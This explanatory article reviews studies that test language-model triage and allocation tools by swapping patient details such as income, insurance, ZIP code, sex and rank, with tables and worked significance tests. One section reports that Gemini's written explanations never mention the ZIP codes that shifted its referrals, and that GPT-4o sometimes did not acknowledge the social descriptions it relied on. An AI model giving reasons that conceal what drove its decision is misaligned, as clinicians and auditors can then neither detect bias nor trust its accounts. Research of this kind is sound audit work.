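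The result from one pair of phrases may depend on their particular wording, so it is better to use several pairs. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) added ZIP codes from six pairs of richer and poorer areas to a single headache case. Wong then counted the pairs in which the poorer ZIP code led to more emergency referrals, a measure the paper calls sign consistency. For GPT-5.4-mini, the pooled results showed a difference of two percentage points (p = 0.03), but the poorer area had more referrals in only two of the six pairs. Wong reasonably declined to call that a reliable effect. If ZIP codes made no difference and ties were impossible, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all six pairs differing in the predicted direction.

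Borderline cases are the most useful to test. Sign consistency works badly when a model sends nearly everyone to the emergency room, because tied pairs count against an effect. Wong also tried an abdominal case, but the models referred every patient, so no phrase could have increased the rate.

### A worked significance test

Suppose a status phrase makes the tool rate 30 of 352 cases as less urgent and 10 as more urgent. The undertriage rate is 8.5% and the overtriage rate is 2.8%. If every change is by one level, the mean shift is (30 − 10) / 352, or about 0.06 levels toward less urgent.

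The exact McNemar test shows whether chance could easily produce such a lopsided result. It sets aside the 312 unchanged cases. If the phrase favoured neither direction, each of the other 40 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, is:

p = 2 × [C(40,30) + C(40,31) + … + C(40,40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0022

C(40,30) is the number of ways to choose 30 cases out of 40. The result is about 1 in 450. An even split of 20 and 20 would give the same 11.4% flip rate but no evidence of direction.

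Testing more phrases makes it more likely that one will appear significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a common and strict remedy, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Our result just passes the threshold of 0.0025 for 20 phrases, but would not pass the threshold of 0.0013 for the 39 phrases that Aljohani and colleagues used.

A tester should count each case only once, because ten runs of 35 cases provide less evidence than 350 different patients would. The tester should also repeat the calculation with the high-status version in place of the baseline, because adding any line to a case might be enough to cause a significant difference from the baseline.

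### Instability and bias in EQUITRIAGE

An audit of gender bias shows why the flip rate and the direction of the flips should be reported separately. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on 9,346 cases built from a Boston hospital's records. Each case had a copy with the patient's sex and first name changed. They divided the number of pairs in which the female version got the less urgent level by the number in which the male version did. A ratio of 1 means that neither sex got the less urgent level more often.

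| Model | Flip rate, sex and name swapped | Flip rate, name, age and sex removed | Female-to-male ratio after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

*Differences between paired cases (Young and Matthews).*

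Nemotron-3-Super changed the most levels, but it rated the woman as less urgent about as often as the man. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed about a quarter as many, yet it rated the woman as less urgent more than twice as often as the man. Before the tests, Young and Matthews had chosen a flip rate above 15% as the sign of systematic bias, which would have flagged Nemotron but not DeepSeek.

Removing the name, age and sex was meant to test a safeguard, but it also provides a noise control. Without those details, the two cases in a pair should read the same, so any remaining flips are probably noise. DeepSeek's flip rate was almost the same with and without the details, but its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00. Swapping the patient's sex therefore mainly pushed its flips in one direction and hardly made them more frequent. The comparison is imperfect because a case without an age may be harder to judge,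 which would add noise.

Results from Gemini-3-Flash show why a neutral edit is useful. The model gave different levels in only two of 499 repeat runs, but replacing the first name with another typical of the same sex and race changed 18.5% of its levels, more than the full swap did. Some of that effect may be an artefact, because Young and Matthews ran the name test through a different online service from the main test.

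The ratio can mislead too. Nemotron's was nearly balanced at 0.92, but the model changed its ratings so often that the male version was rated less urgent in a net 1.8% of pairs. Gemini's net effect against women was about the same size, 1.7%, although its ratio looks much worse. An overall ratio can also hide opposite effects in different groups of patients. GPT-4.1-Nano's was 1.11 overall, but 0.80 for patients under 45 and 1.68 for those aged 65 and over. An audit should report the number of changes in each direction, broken down by age and complaint.

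### Using a model to audit nurses

Paired cases can also reveal patterns in human decisions. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict the scores that nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital had given. Its predictions agreed with the nurses' scores about as well as human raters agree with one another in published studies. A second model then rewrote 72,444 other records with the patient's sex changed, and the researchers compared the predicted scores for the two versions. Because the first model was trained to reproduce the nurses' scores, any consistent difference might come from the nurses' decisions.

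The predicted score differed in 8.4% of pairs, and the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get the less urgent score. Almost all of the gap came from female nurses' records. The model's inputs included the nurse's sex, so Guerra-Adames and colleagues take this difference between nurses as a sign that the model had learned real patterns in the records.

Rewriting the notes may itself affect the scores. When the researchers hid the recorded sex and changed only the wording of the notes, the scores became more urgent on balance by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether they changed the patient from male to female or the reverse. The rewriting apparently affected the scores far more than the patient's sex did. Combining swaps in both directions should cancel most of this effect, but a neutral rewrite would have been a better check.

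Guerra-Adames and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis about the records, not proof of how nurses treat patients. A nurse who takes a woman's pain less seriously may also describe it more mildly, and the nurse's description stays in both versions of the record. The same method could test for an effect of insurance type, but it would have the same limitation.

### Context that should change the answer

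Some social details have clinical consequences. On a freezing night, homelessness is a good reason not to discharge a patient with a fever. It may also affect acuity if the patient has been outside for hours and could have hypothermia. It doesn't affect how urgent a cut finger is in July. The word "homeless" alone can indicate both social status and medical risk, much as delaying care because of its cost did in Zhang's case, so a tester should state the weather and how long the patient was outside.

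Aljohani and colleagues treated housing, income and insurance as irrelevant to the ESI level unless the case included a clinical reason to consider them. They separately analysed details such as a recent hospital stay or an ambulance crew's advance warning, because these may indicate how ill the patient is.

Disposition is harder to judge. Wong accepts that an emergency referral may be right for an uninsured patient who could not get a prompt appointment elsewhere. But a ZIP code describes a neighbourhood and doesn't show whether a particular patient has a doctor. A test should therefore record acuity and disposition separately. The tester should also decide in advance which shifts would be defensible, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did, because people can find a clinical excuse for almost any shift afterwards.

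### From a short case to a real chart

A tool that passes tests using short written cases may still fail in a hospital. Young and Matthews note that their cases leave out much of what a triage nurse observes, including how the patient looks, breathes and walks. Real charts also contain proxies for social standing, and Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a model may respond to these proxies even if it ignores an explicit label.

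The results of Aljohani and colleagues suggest that tidy cases can make a model look steadier than it is. When the researchers repeated their test on 245 cases in the style of the ESI handbook, GPT-OSS-120B kept its baseline triage level after 74% of the added lines about race or language, compared with 47% for the real visits. Eight of the nine models they compared were steadier on the handbook-style cases. These cases may have clearer answers, and some models may have seen similar ones in training. The researchers also selected the real visits for good documentation, so sparse notes could produce even larger shifts.

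A long chart might weaken the effect of a single phrase by surrounding it with clinical detail, or strengthen the effect by repeating the description across notes. *DeVisE* (2025), which edited patient details in intensive care notes, found that demographic changes had smaller but still systematic effects. A hospital would get the most relevant test by changing the status details wherever they appear in its own past charts and running those charts through the whole tool rather than the language model alone.

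## How language models respond to a patient's income, insurance and housing

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, ran the largest counterfactual test of language models in emergency medicine. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeated each case with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The symptoms stayed the same while the patient's race, gender, sexuality, income or housing changed.

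Models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health evaluation more often for patients who were unhoused, Black or LGBTQIA+, according to UCSF CODEX's summary, *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. But they recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that these patterns appeared in all nine models.

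With 1.7 million answers, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant, so the size of the effects matters more. A smaller draft of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives some idea of their size. It used 500 cases and 23 descriptions, and asked the models to call each patient urgent or non-urgent. Across the models, unhoused patients and four other groups, none of them low-income patients, were only 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to be called urgent than patients with no description. The effects on mental health recommendations were far larger. On average, a description changed how often Qwen-2-72B recommended a mental health assessment by 25 points, while no model's average change on urgency exceeded 2.3 points.

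The small effect on urgency is only partly reassuring, because the model had only two answers to choose from. If it would call both ESI level 2 and level 3 urgent, its answer would not change when a patient moves from level 2 to level 3, which can add hours to the patient's wait.

Later tests with the same four questions show little sign that the problem is disappearing. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o, and it rated several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing for them. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. Its advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across 20 social descriptions, but it recommended mental health screening in 78% to 87% of answers about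 unhoused patients, compared with 9% when the case gave no social description.

The direction of the bias can also change with the patient's complaint. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) found that low-income patients had 49% higher odds of a mental health recommendation than patients with no sociodemographic description. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that homeless patients got 7.7 percentage points fewer mental health referrals and low-income patients got 4 points more brain scans. Both dizziness results are the opposite of what the 1,000-case study would suggest. The differences shrank when the case description made the diagnosis clearer, much as differences between nurses' decisions shrink when a protocol specifies what to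 do.

### One headache, three models

Wong's study shows more closely how a model can change its advice without changing its assessment of the illness. The patient in the study has had a constant headache for two weeks, with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent evaluation in anyone. Wong asked three models for a diagnosis, a severity rating from 1 to 10, a level of urgency, a disposition (emergency room, doctor's appointment or self-care) and a short explanation.

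One version of the case contained no social information. Five others each added a sentence in the patient's voice, such as "I'm uninsured." Each model answered each version 30 times.

| Model | Lowest emergency referral rate | Highest emergency referral rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% (lives in a nicer postcode) | 73% (uninsured, or in public housing) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% (private insurance through a finance job) | 100% (uninsured) |
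| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% (two jobs and no insurance) | 100% (uninsured) |

*Emergency referrals for the same headache with different social descriptions (Wong).*

Gemini's average severity rating for the headache stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 for every description, even though the share of patients it sent to the emergency room ranged from less than a quarter to more than half.

According to Wong's summary, all three models refer poorer patients more often. The result for GPT-5.4-mini does not fit this, because its lowest rate was for an uninsured patient who works two jobs. The gap between its highest and lowest rates is also only four runs out of 30. A Fisher exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.11 for that gap, without correcting for the selection of the highest and lowest of six rates. Wong treats this model's result as suggestive. The Gemini gap, seven runs against 22, is very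 unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002), and so is Claude's.

These tests show that Gemini and Claude respond reliably to the sentences added to this particular text. Every run used the same headache, so the models might respond differently to chest pain or a feverish child. The exact percentages are also quite uncertain, because each description was run only thirty times.

Wong then replaced the stated description with only a ZIP code. Gemini referred 75.1% of patients from the poorer areas to the emergency room and 63.7% of those from the richer areas, a gap of 11.4 points. The poorer area had more referrals in all six pairs, with gaps from 7.3 points in Chicago to 16 points in New York. When Wong reran the test with less randomness in the model's choice of words, the overall gap was 11.9 points and the poorer area had more referrals in five of the six pairs.

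Gemini may have been responding to something other than income, such as racial composition or population density, which often vary with income and which the test did not control for. Wong argues that it was not simply recognising famous neighbourhoods, since it also responded to obscure ZIP codes in Houston and Philadelphia. The gap also did not closely follow the difference in income. The Washington pair had the smallest ratio of incomes, 2.4 to 1, but an above-average gap of 12.7 points. With 150 runs per ZIP code, chance could account for much of the variation between cities.

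Claude showed practically no ZIP code effect (0.1 points), and GPT-5.4-mini showed the small, inconsistent one described earlier. Wong concludes that all three models act on a stated status but only Gemini infers it from an address. The difference between the models is probably smaller than that, because a poor ZIP code could hardly have raised the other two models' emergency room rates. The published p-values imply that GPT-5.4-mini sent about 98% of patients to the emergency room whatever their ZIP code, and Claude almost certainly sent nearly all of them. A rich ZIP code could still have lowered these rates but did not, whereas private insurance lowered Claude's to 63%. This suggests that Claude is less sensitive to addresses than to stated insurance.

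### Levels for children in the waiting room

Wong's patients were at home deciding where to go, while Aljohani and colleagues asked models about children already in the emergency department. The Aljohani study also measured ESI levels instead of disposition, and told the models to ignore income, insurance, neighbourhood and housing.

The urgency levels given by Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, varied with neighbourhood income. The model gave a less urgent level than its baseline in 14.49% of cases when an added line put the child in a high-income neighbourhood, compared with 3.12% when the line put the child in a low-income area.

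| Added description | Less urgent than baseline | More urgent than baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Low-deprivation neighbourhood | 13.6% | 2.6% |
| High-deprivation neighbourhood | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |

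*Share of 352 children's cases in which Qwen2.5-7B changed its ESI level (Aljohani and colleagues).*

In all four pairs, the child with the better circumstances came out as less urgent. Subtracting the second column from the first for each description, then taking the difference within each pair, gives an effect of 31 percentage points for housing, 18 for neighbourhood income, 11 for deprivation and 8 for insurance. A comparison with the baseline alone would have suggested a bias against uninsured children, because they also tended to move to a less urgent level, though less often than children with commercial insurance.

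Aljohani and colleagues also trained a version of this model further on triage cases. Its judgments shifted much less, but the remaining shifts were in the same direction. By the same calculation, the better-off child came out 3 to 5 points less urgent in every pair.

Across all the socioeconomic descriptions, stability varied enormously between models:

| Model | Level unchanged | Moved by more than one level |
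|---|---|---|
| MedLLaMA2-7B | 93.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.2% | 1.4% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | 79.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 74.2% | 4.8% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 59.0% | 29.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.2% | 22.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 29.3% | 42.4% |

*Response to added lines about insurance, income, deprivation and housing, for models without further triage training (Aljohani and colleagues).*

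The number in most of these names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values set during training. Size did not guarantee stability, since the larger Qwen and MedGemma models changed their answers more often than the smaller ones. Medical training didn't guarantee it either, since MedLLaMA2 and MedGemma, both medical models, are at the top and bottom of the table.

MedLLaMA2 may be stable only because it ignores most added lines. Aljohani and colleagues report the check with urgent clinical findings only for the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The table combines the results for rich and poor descriptions, so it shows how easily each model's answer changes but not whether the changes favour rich or poor patients.

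### Proxies that point the same way for everyone

Hospital notes seldom state a patient's income as plainly as these tests do. Zhang's 32 pairs of proxies are somewhat closer to ordinary notes, with details such as missed appointments, night shifts, and a home far from shops selling fresh food. Zhang added them to 220 visits from a Boston hospital and compared the triage levels gpt-4o-mini assigned with the favourable and unfavourable versions of each detail.

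The two versions led to significantly different average levels for about three-quarters of the proxies. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 32 tests, so most of these differences must be real. Some are still defensible because several descriptions include clinical information, such as the fact that the uninsured patient had delayed care.

Other proxies shifted the level in the same direction in both versions. Zhang interprets this as the model reacting to certain words without understanding them, but there was no neutral sentence for comparison, so the model may have been reacting to the extra text. Either way, the shift puts patients whose notes mention the topic at an advantage or disadvantage compared with patients whose notes don't.

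One of Zhang's examples shows how a proxy can favour a group that nobody mentioned. The model rates patients who arrive by ambulance as more urgent, and at the Boston hospital, White patients were more likely to arrive that way than Black patients with the same acuity level. A model with no information about race would therefore tend to rate White patients as more urgent. Similarly, in the children's cases, Qwen2.5-7B gave a more urgent level to 27.6% of children when the added line said that an ambulance crew had called ahead. But ambulance patients often are sicker, so a hospital could not simply instruct a model to ignore how people arrived.

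### Executives, donors and celebrities

Income and insurance are rather different from the kind of standing that got trustees noticed at NYU Langone. The closest test of that kind of standing is *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026). In October 2025, Gandhi and Balas made an OpenAI model, gpt-5-chat-latest, choose which patient in each of 30,618 pairs should get a scarce service, such as an early specialist appointment or a place in a home monitoring programme. They told the model that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit.

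The model consistently chose against the prominent patient. When two patients differed in only one respect, an even-handed model would pick each half the time. By the researchers' estimates, this one picked:

- a high-status professional over an hourly worker 30.5% of the time
- a friend of the hospital's leadership over someone with no connection 30.6% of the time
- a major donor over a non-donor 32.0% of the time
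- a person with a large public following over an unknown one 33.9% of the time

Of the five elite occupations, the model chose chief executives least often and surgeons most often, but it still chose hourly workers far more often than surgeons. It also favoured patients who looked dishevelled, and it favoured Black, Asian and Indigenous patients over White patients. The model chose whichever patient came first in the text 76.6% of the time, which Gandhi and Balas accounted for by averaging over both positions.

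Wealth would ordinarily be relevant to two of the seven services, a grant for rehabilitation equipment and a package of financial support. The penalty for a prestigious job was largest for the financial support, but it appeared in all seven scenarios.

None of the scenarios involved assigning an acuity level, so the study can't show that the model would put a chief executive at level 3 and a cleaner with the same symptoms at level 2. A forced choice also magnifies weak preferences, because the model cannot rate two patients as equal. The task is more like choosing which of two level 3 patients gets the next free room. For that decision, the results suggest this model would do roughly the opposite of what administrators wanted, according to staff who spoke to the Times.

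### Where the poorer patient does worse

Wong's term "protective" is too generous as a general description of language models, although several of these results suggest that they lean towards disadvantaged patients. The missing scans in the 1,000-case study are one exception, and a small epilepsy study found a starker one.

In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) gave six leading models of late 2025 the case of a patient who had collapsed three times, shaking, unconscious and incontinent. The patient was described as either a male banker from Texas or an undocumented woman from Mexico with dirty clothes and a bad smell. The models correctly named epilepsy as the likely diagnosis in 58% of answers about the banker and 13% of those about the woman. In a second case, about a patient who had a seizure despite taking medication, they recommended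 the right change of treatment in 63% of answers when the patient was an investment banker and 38% when the patient was an unemployed woman in tattered clothes.

The study cannot show how much of this gap comes from wealth, because the two versions also differ in sex and nationality. Sex can legitimately affect the diagnosis, since some conditions that resemble epilepsy are more common in women. There were only two cases, with ten runs per model, and results varied between models. Gemini 3 Pro chose the right treatment for 70% of the bankers and none of the women, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 was right every time for both. Still, the study gives reason not to treat a high referral rate as evidence of good care, because a model could send a poor patient to hospital promptly and then suggest the wrong diagnosis to the doctor there.

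Tests of the newest models are lacking. The three models in Wong's study were recent in June 2026, but they were the cheaper models that companies use for large volumes of queries. The larger models from the same developers may behave differently.

### Why poverty might raise urgency

Wong attributes the headache results to the models assuming that poorer patients can't get follow-up care. The reasoning would be that an insured patient can see a specialist within days, but an uninsured one may never be seen unless the hospital sees them now. If Wong is right, status should change the disposition but not the judgment of danger. Gemini's results match this prediction well, but its severity rating hardly moves from 8 and may be too coarse to show a small change in concern.

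Access to follow-up care explains the results in the children's cases poorly. ESI levels are not supposed to reflect such access, yet they changed too. If access were the main reason, the most direct statements about it should have had the largest effects, but they had some of the smallest. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between a child with no regular doctor and a child with one was 7 points, about the same as the gap for insurance and far below the 31-point gap for housing.

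Another possibility is that models are cautious with anyone who seems vulnerable. Gandhi and Balas point out that developers train models to avoid discrimination, which could plausibly lead a model to mark down patients who show signs of privilege. Such caution would explain the large effect of homelessness, the preference for dishevelled patients, and the extra mental health referrals. It would also explain why models differ from people, who usually give the better-off the benefit of the doubt.

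But this caution, if it exists, is selective. When the added line mentioned an active substance use disorder, Qwen2.5-7B gave a less urgent level to 19.9% of cases and a more urgent one to only 6.5%, though many people would consider such patients vulnerable. The smaller number of mental health referrals for homeless patients with dizziness and the wrong answers about the woman with seizures are also hard to reconcile with a general tendency to protect vulnerable patients.

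The effect could also come from better-off patients, if models treat signs of comfort as signs of health. Mentioning stable housing lowered Qwen2.5-7B's urgency rating in 18.2% of the children's cases and raised it in 0.6%. However, almost any unremarkable detail tended to lower the rating. A line saying that the child had arrived on a weekday during the daytime lowered it in 16.5% of cases and raised it in 3.4%, nearly the same as for a high-income neighbourhood. The model may treat an ordinary detail as a sign that nothing much is wrong, and wealth may be only one such detail.

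No single explanation covers all the models. Assumptions about follow-up care seem to explain Gemini's behaviour best, while some mixture of reassurance and caution fits Qwen2.5-7B better. Wong could distinguish between the possible explanations for Gemini by adding a sentence such as "I can see my doctor tomorrow" to both the richer and the poorer versions. If access to care explains the gap between the two versions, the gap should mostly disappear.

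### Written reasons that leave status out

Gemini's explanations do not reveal how, if at all, a patient's ZIP code affected its decisions. Wong found that none of 2,100 answers to cases with a ZIP code mentioned income, cost, access to care, location or the ZIP code itself. The explanations listed the same worrying symptoms whether or not the model sent the patient to the emergency room. When the patient's status was stated outright, 118 of 450 answers from the three models contained words related to access, cost or insurance, but nearly all of these mentions were incidental.

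Language models write their answers from beginning to end, and Wong's format listed the explanation after the disposition. If Gemini kept to that order, the visible explanation came too late to influence the choice and could only justify it.

GPT-4o acknowledged the influence of social descriptions more often in the draft study by Omar and colleagues. They questioned it about 40 cases in which it had recommended a mental health assessment for a patient with a social description but not for the same patient without one. In 30 of them, it explicitly relied on the description, often arguing that unhoused or LGBTQIA+ patients are more vulnerable to mental illness. It withdrew 20 of these recommendations when challenged. In the other ten, it did not acknowledge the influence, and it withdrew only four recommendations. Models may well acknowledge such influences more often when recommending mental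 health assessments, where many people regard vulnerability as a respectable reason, than when sending someone to hospital because of a ZIP code.

The OpenEvidence audit found something between the two. It examined 193 written explanations and traced the differences between patients to their structure and tone.

A nurse who reads Gemini's advice about one patient will therefore find sound medical reasons for whatever it recommends, which makes bias hard to detect from a single case. The chart of the trustee who was moved up to level 2 after a phone call would look reasonable too. But with Gemini, someone can run the case again with a different ZIP code and see whether the advice changes.

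### When sending the poorer patient to hospital is right

Wong accepts that an emergency referral may be good advice for a patient who can't get a prompt appointment. If such a patient is told to see a specialist next week, they may go without care. Doctors regularly consider access to care when deciding whether someone can safely go home.

A rough calculation shows when the argument works. Suppose an appointment, if the patient gets one, would come soon enough to prevent harm. Sending the patient to hospital is then worthwhile if:

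chance the symptoms are dangerous × chance of not getting a prompt appointment × harm if nobody examines the patient > cost of the hospital visit

Suppose the harm of going without prompt care for a dangerous illness is 50 times the cost of a hospital visit. If a patient has a 5% chance of such an illness and a 90% chance of getting a prompt appointment, the expected harm of seeking an appointment instead of going to hospital is 0.05 × 0.1 × 50, or a quarter of the cost of the visit, so an appointment is the better choice. If the chance of an appointment is only 40%, the expected harm is one and a half times the cost, and the patient should go to hospital even though the symptoms are the same.

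When the symptoms are more alarming, with say a 30% chance of a dangerous illness, even a patient who can easily get an appointment should go to hospital. Wong puts the headache in this category because it needs urgent evaluation whatever the patient's means. On that view, Gemini was wrong to send only 23% of the patients from nicer postcodes to the emergency room, even if they had better access to a specialist. Its treatment of the uninsured was also wrong, but less so.

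Wong also raises objections that apply even to a borderline case. A patient from a poor area may well have a good doctor, but the model never mentions its assumption that they don't, so the patient can't correct it. An unnecessary emergency visit is also expensive, and the bill is hardest to pay for the people the model is most inclined to send. These are reasons for the model to ask whether the patient can see a doctor this week. If not, it can reasonably advise a hospital visit and explain why.

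Access to follow-up care is not a reason to change an ESI level. A child in the waiting room will see a clinician either way, and the level determines how long that child and the other patients wait. A better argument for giving poorer patients more urgent levels is that they may be sicker than their charts show, because more of their illnesses go undiagnosed. That may be true on average, but the evidence is much too weak to justify shifts as large as Qwen2.5-7B's. In the Californian records, the risk of undertriage rose by about a tenth of a percentage point with each standard deviation of neighbourhood deprivation, whereas the model's levels for children from rich and poor neighbourhoods differed by a net 18 points.

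An adult with moderate abdominal pain and a heart rate of 104 could reasonably be triaged as level 2 or level 3, and having no insurance should not decide which. Insurance may matter a few hours later, if the scan is unclear and the doctor wants the patient examined again the next day. A patient without a regular doctor might then need to stay overnight instead of going home and returning to the clinic in the morning.

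## How language models respond to rank and authority

The text given to a triage tool may mention the rank of the patient or of a colleague. For example, a note may record that an adult with abdominal pain is a surgeon, or that the head of surgery suspects appendicitis. A patient's rank doesn't indicate how ill they are, so it should not affect the acuity level. A senior colleague's opinion deserves more weight, because senior doctors are often right and a model that ignored them would make more mistakes.

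### Head nurses, surgeons and one sleeping bag

*The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (Eunna Lee, 2026) tested how six models treat people of different rank who compete for help. Lee first measured how the models rated social authority and clinical priority separately. For social authority, the models ranked ten people by how suitable they would be to check incoming reports and judge their reliability. Professors and prosecutors usually ranked highest, and painters, salesmen and students near the bottom. For clinical priority, the models ranked ten severely injured people in a disaster.

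Lee compared the models' rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The models agreed more about social authority, or whom to believe (an average of 0.78), than about clinical priority (0.48). For example, five models put a pregnant patient third or fourth for treatment, and Qwen put her last. However, Lee had deliberately made every injury sound severe, which makes it hard to agree on a clinical order.

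The main experiment concerned two people. Alex has a stiff hand, and Riley has a ringing ear and trouble hearing. Each model chose between them 200 times in each of these conditions:

1. Clinical baseline: who should receive treatment first?
2. Disaster: only one sleeping bag is left. Who gets it?
3. The same disaster, with Alex as a head nurse and Riley as a student nurse.
4. The same disaster, with Alex as a surgeon and Riley as a nurse.
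5. Alex is a surgeon with an official medical report, and Riley is a nurse without one.

| Model | Treatment first | Sleeping bag, no jobs | Head nurse against student nurse | Surgeon against nurse | Surgeon with report against nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 | 161 | 180 | 197 | 139 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 147 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 182 |
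| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 38 | 200 | 193 | 196 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51 | 198 | 200 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 37 | 85 | 87 | 167 |

*Number of runs out of 200 in which each model chose Alex, who has the higher rank whenever the text gives jobs (Lee).*

Most models changed their choices when the scenario was set in a disaster, even before it gave anyone a job. Ringing in the ear can be a sign of head injury, which matters for treatment, while a working hand helps a person survive.

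Adding the nursing jobs clearly raised the senior person's priority in two models. Grok gave Alex the sleeping bag in 38 runs without jobs and in all 200 when Alex was a head nurse. Qwen's count rose from 37 to 85. Claude chose Alex slightly more often with the jobs, but its choices of Riley rose almost as much, from 0 to 18. Claude refused to choose in 39 runs without jobs and in only two with them, so the jobs mainly reduced its refusals. Gemini, GPT and Llama chose Alex almost every time even without the jobs, so rank could barely raise their counts.

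In Llama, the surgeon's rank had the opposite effect. Alex got the sleeping bag in 200 runs as a head nurse, 33 as a surgeon and 2 as a surgeon with a medical report. Lee suggests that Llama may have judged a surgeon with a stiff hand less useful in a disaster than a nurse who can still work.

These results are hard to attribute to rank alone, because Alex, who had the stiff hand, always held the senior job in Lee's experiment. Grok may have favoured the head nurse because of seniority or because a nurse's hands seemed worth protecting in a disaster. A version with Riley as the head nurse would have helped to separate these explanations. Each condition also used a single text, so the results may not carry over to other texts.

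A more basic limit is that only the clinical baseline includes questions about treatment, and those questions don't mention anyone's job. Lee therefore did not test whether a head nurse would be treated before a student nurse, let alone whether a model would give the head nurse a more urgent ESI level.

Favouring the head nurse could be right in a disaster. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) lists instrumental value, a person's usefulness to others, among the recognised principles for sharing scarce medical resources. A nurse who gets a night's sleep may treat dozens of people the next day. But this argument depends on her ability to help, not her seniority, so it would favour a junior nurse who can work over a surgeon who cannot operate. It hardly ever applies in an ordinary emergency department, where the surgeon with abdominal pain will not be working that shift.

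### Changes in the comparison

Qwen's clinical preference also changed with the number of complaints. It placed the hand injury above the ear complaint in the ranking of ten, but put the ear complaint first in 199 of 200 runs when those were the only two options. Lee suggests that a model relies on broad rules when the list is long and reasons more about what each symptom might mean when there are only two cases. The ranking of ten was also set in a disaster and the pair was not, so the number of complaints may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, a hospital that tested a tool on pairs of patients could not assume that it would rank a full waiting room in the same order.

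Removing job titles from a case can also change how a model uses the rest of it, including medical evidence. When Lee kept Alex's medical report but removed both jobs, Claude refused to choose in 194 of 200 runs, compared with 44 when the jobs were included. Llama chose Alex twice when the case identified Alex as a surgeon, and every time when the jobs were removed.

Lee also tested whose account of events the models accepted, which is relevant to how they might treat reports of pain. A surgeon and a painter had the same eye injury, and each blamed the other. When Lee left out their jobs, all six models treated the two alike in every run. When Lee included them, Gemini blamed the painter in 146 runs, Qwen in 171 and Grok in 193, while the other three models almost never took sides. Deference is not the only possible explanation, since a painter could plausibly hit someone with a brush by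 accident, and the models may have associated surgeons with steady hands.

In another dispute, a professor and a student each claimed that the other had struck first. One had a bruised face and a medical report, and the other claimed a broken foot but had no report. When the student had the report, GPT gave protective advice only to the student in 130 runs. When the professor had it, GPT gave such advice only to the professor in three runs and nearly always advised both. The report helped the professor more with Claude, which advised only the person with the report in 61 runs when that was the student and in 95 when it was the professor.

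Such patterns may change from one version of a model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the nurse over the surgeon with a report, much as Llama did, but the later Claude Sonnet 5 did not. Results also differ between tasks. The OpenAI model that Gandhi and Balas tested usually chose against the prominent patient. These results do not show that language models in general favour people of high rank, as US military doctors favoured patients who outranked them.

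### Rankings that contradict themselves

Lee noticed that some models made circular choices when comparing patients in pairs. For example, a model might put Ana before Ben, Ben before Carla, and Carla before Ana. Each choice might look sensible, but no order of the three patients satisfies them all. Who goes first then depends on how the software happens to resolve the contradiction.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured how often this happens in emergency triage. They gave three small open models the ESI criteria and pairs of patients drawn from 500 visits to a Boston hospital, and asked which patient should go first. Each model judged about 40% of all possible pairs, in two separate runs. The researchers then calculated a consistency score:

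consistency = 1 − (circular triples / largest possible number of circular triples)

A score of 1 means no contradictions, and choosing at random for every pair would give a score close to 0. Llama scored 0.90, DeepSeek 0.84 and Qwen 0.82. For a list this long, those scores mean roughly one triple in 40 was circular for Llama and one in 22 for Qwen.

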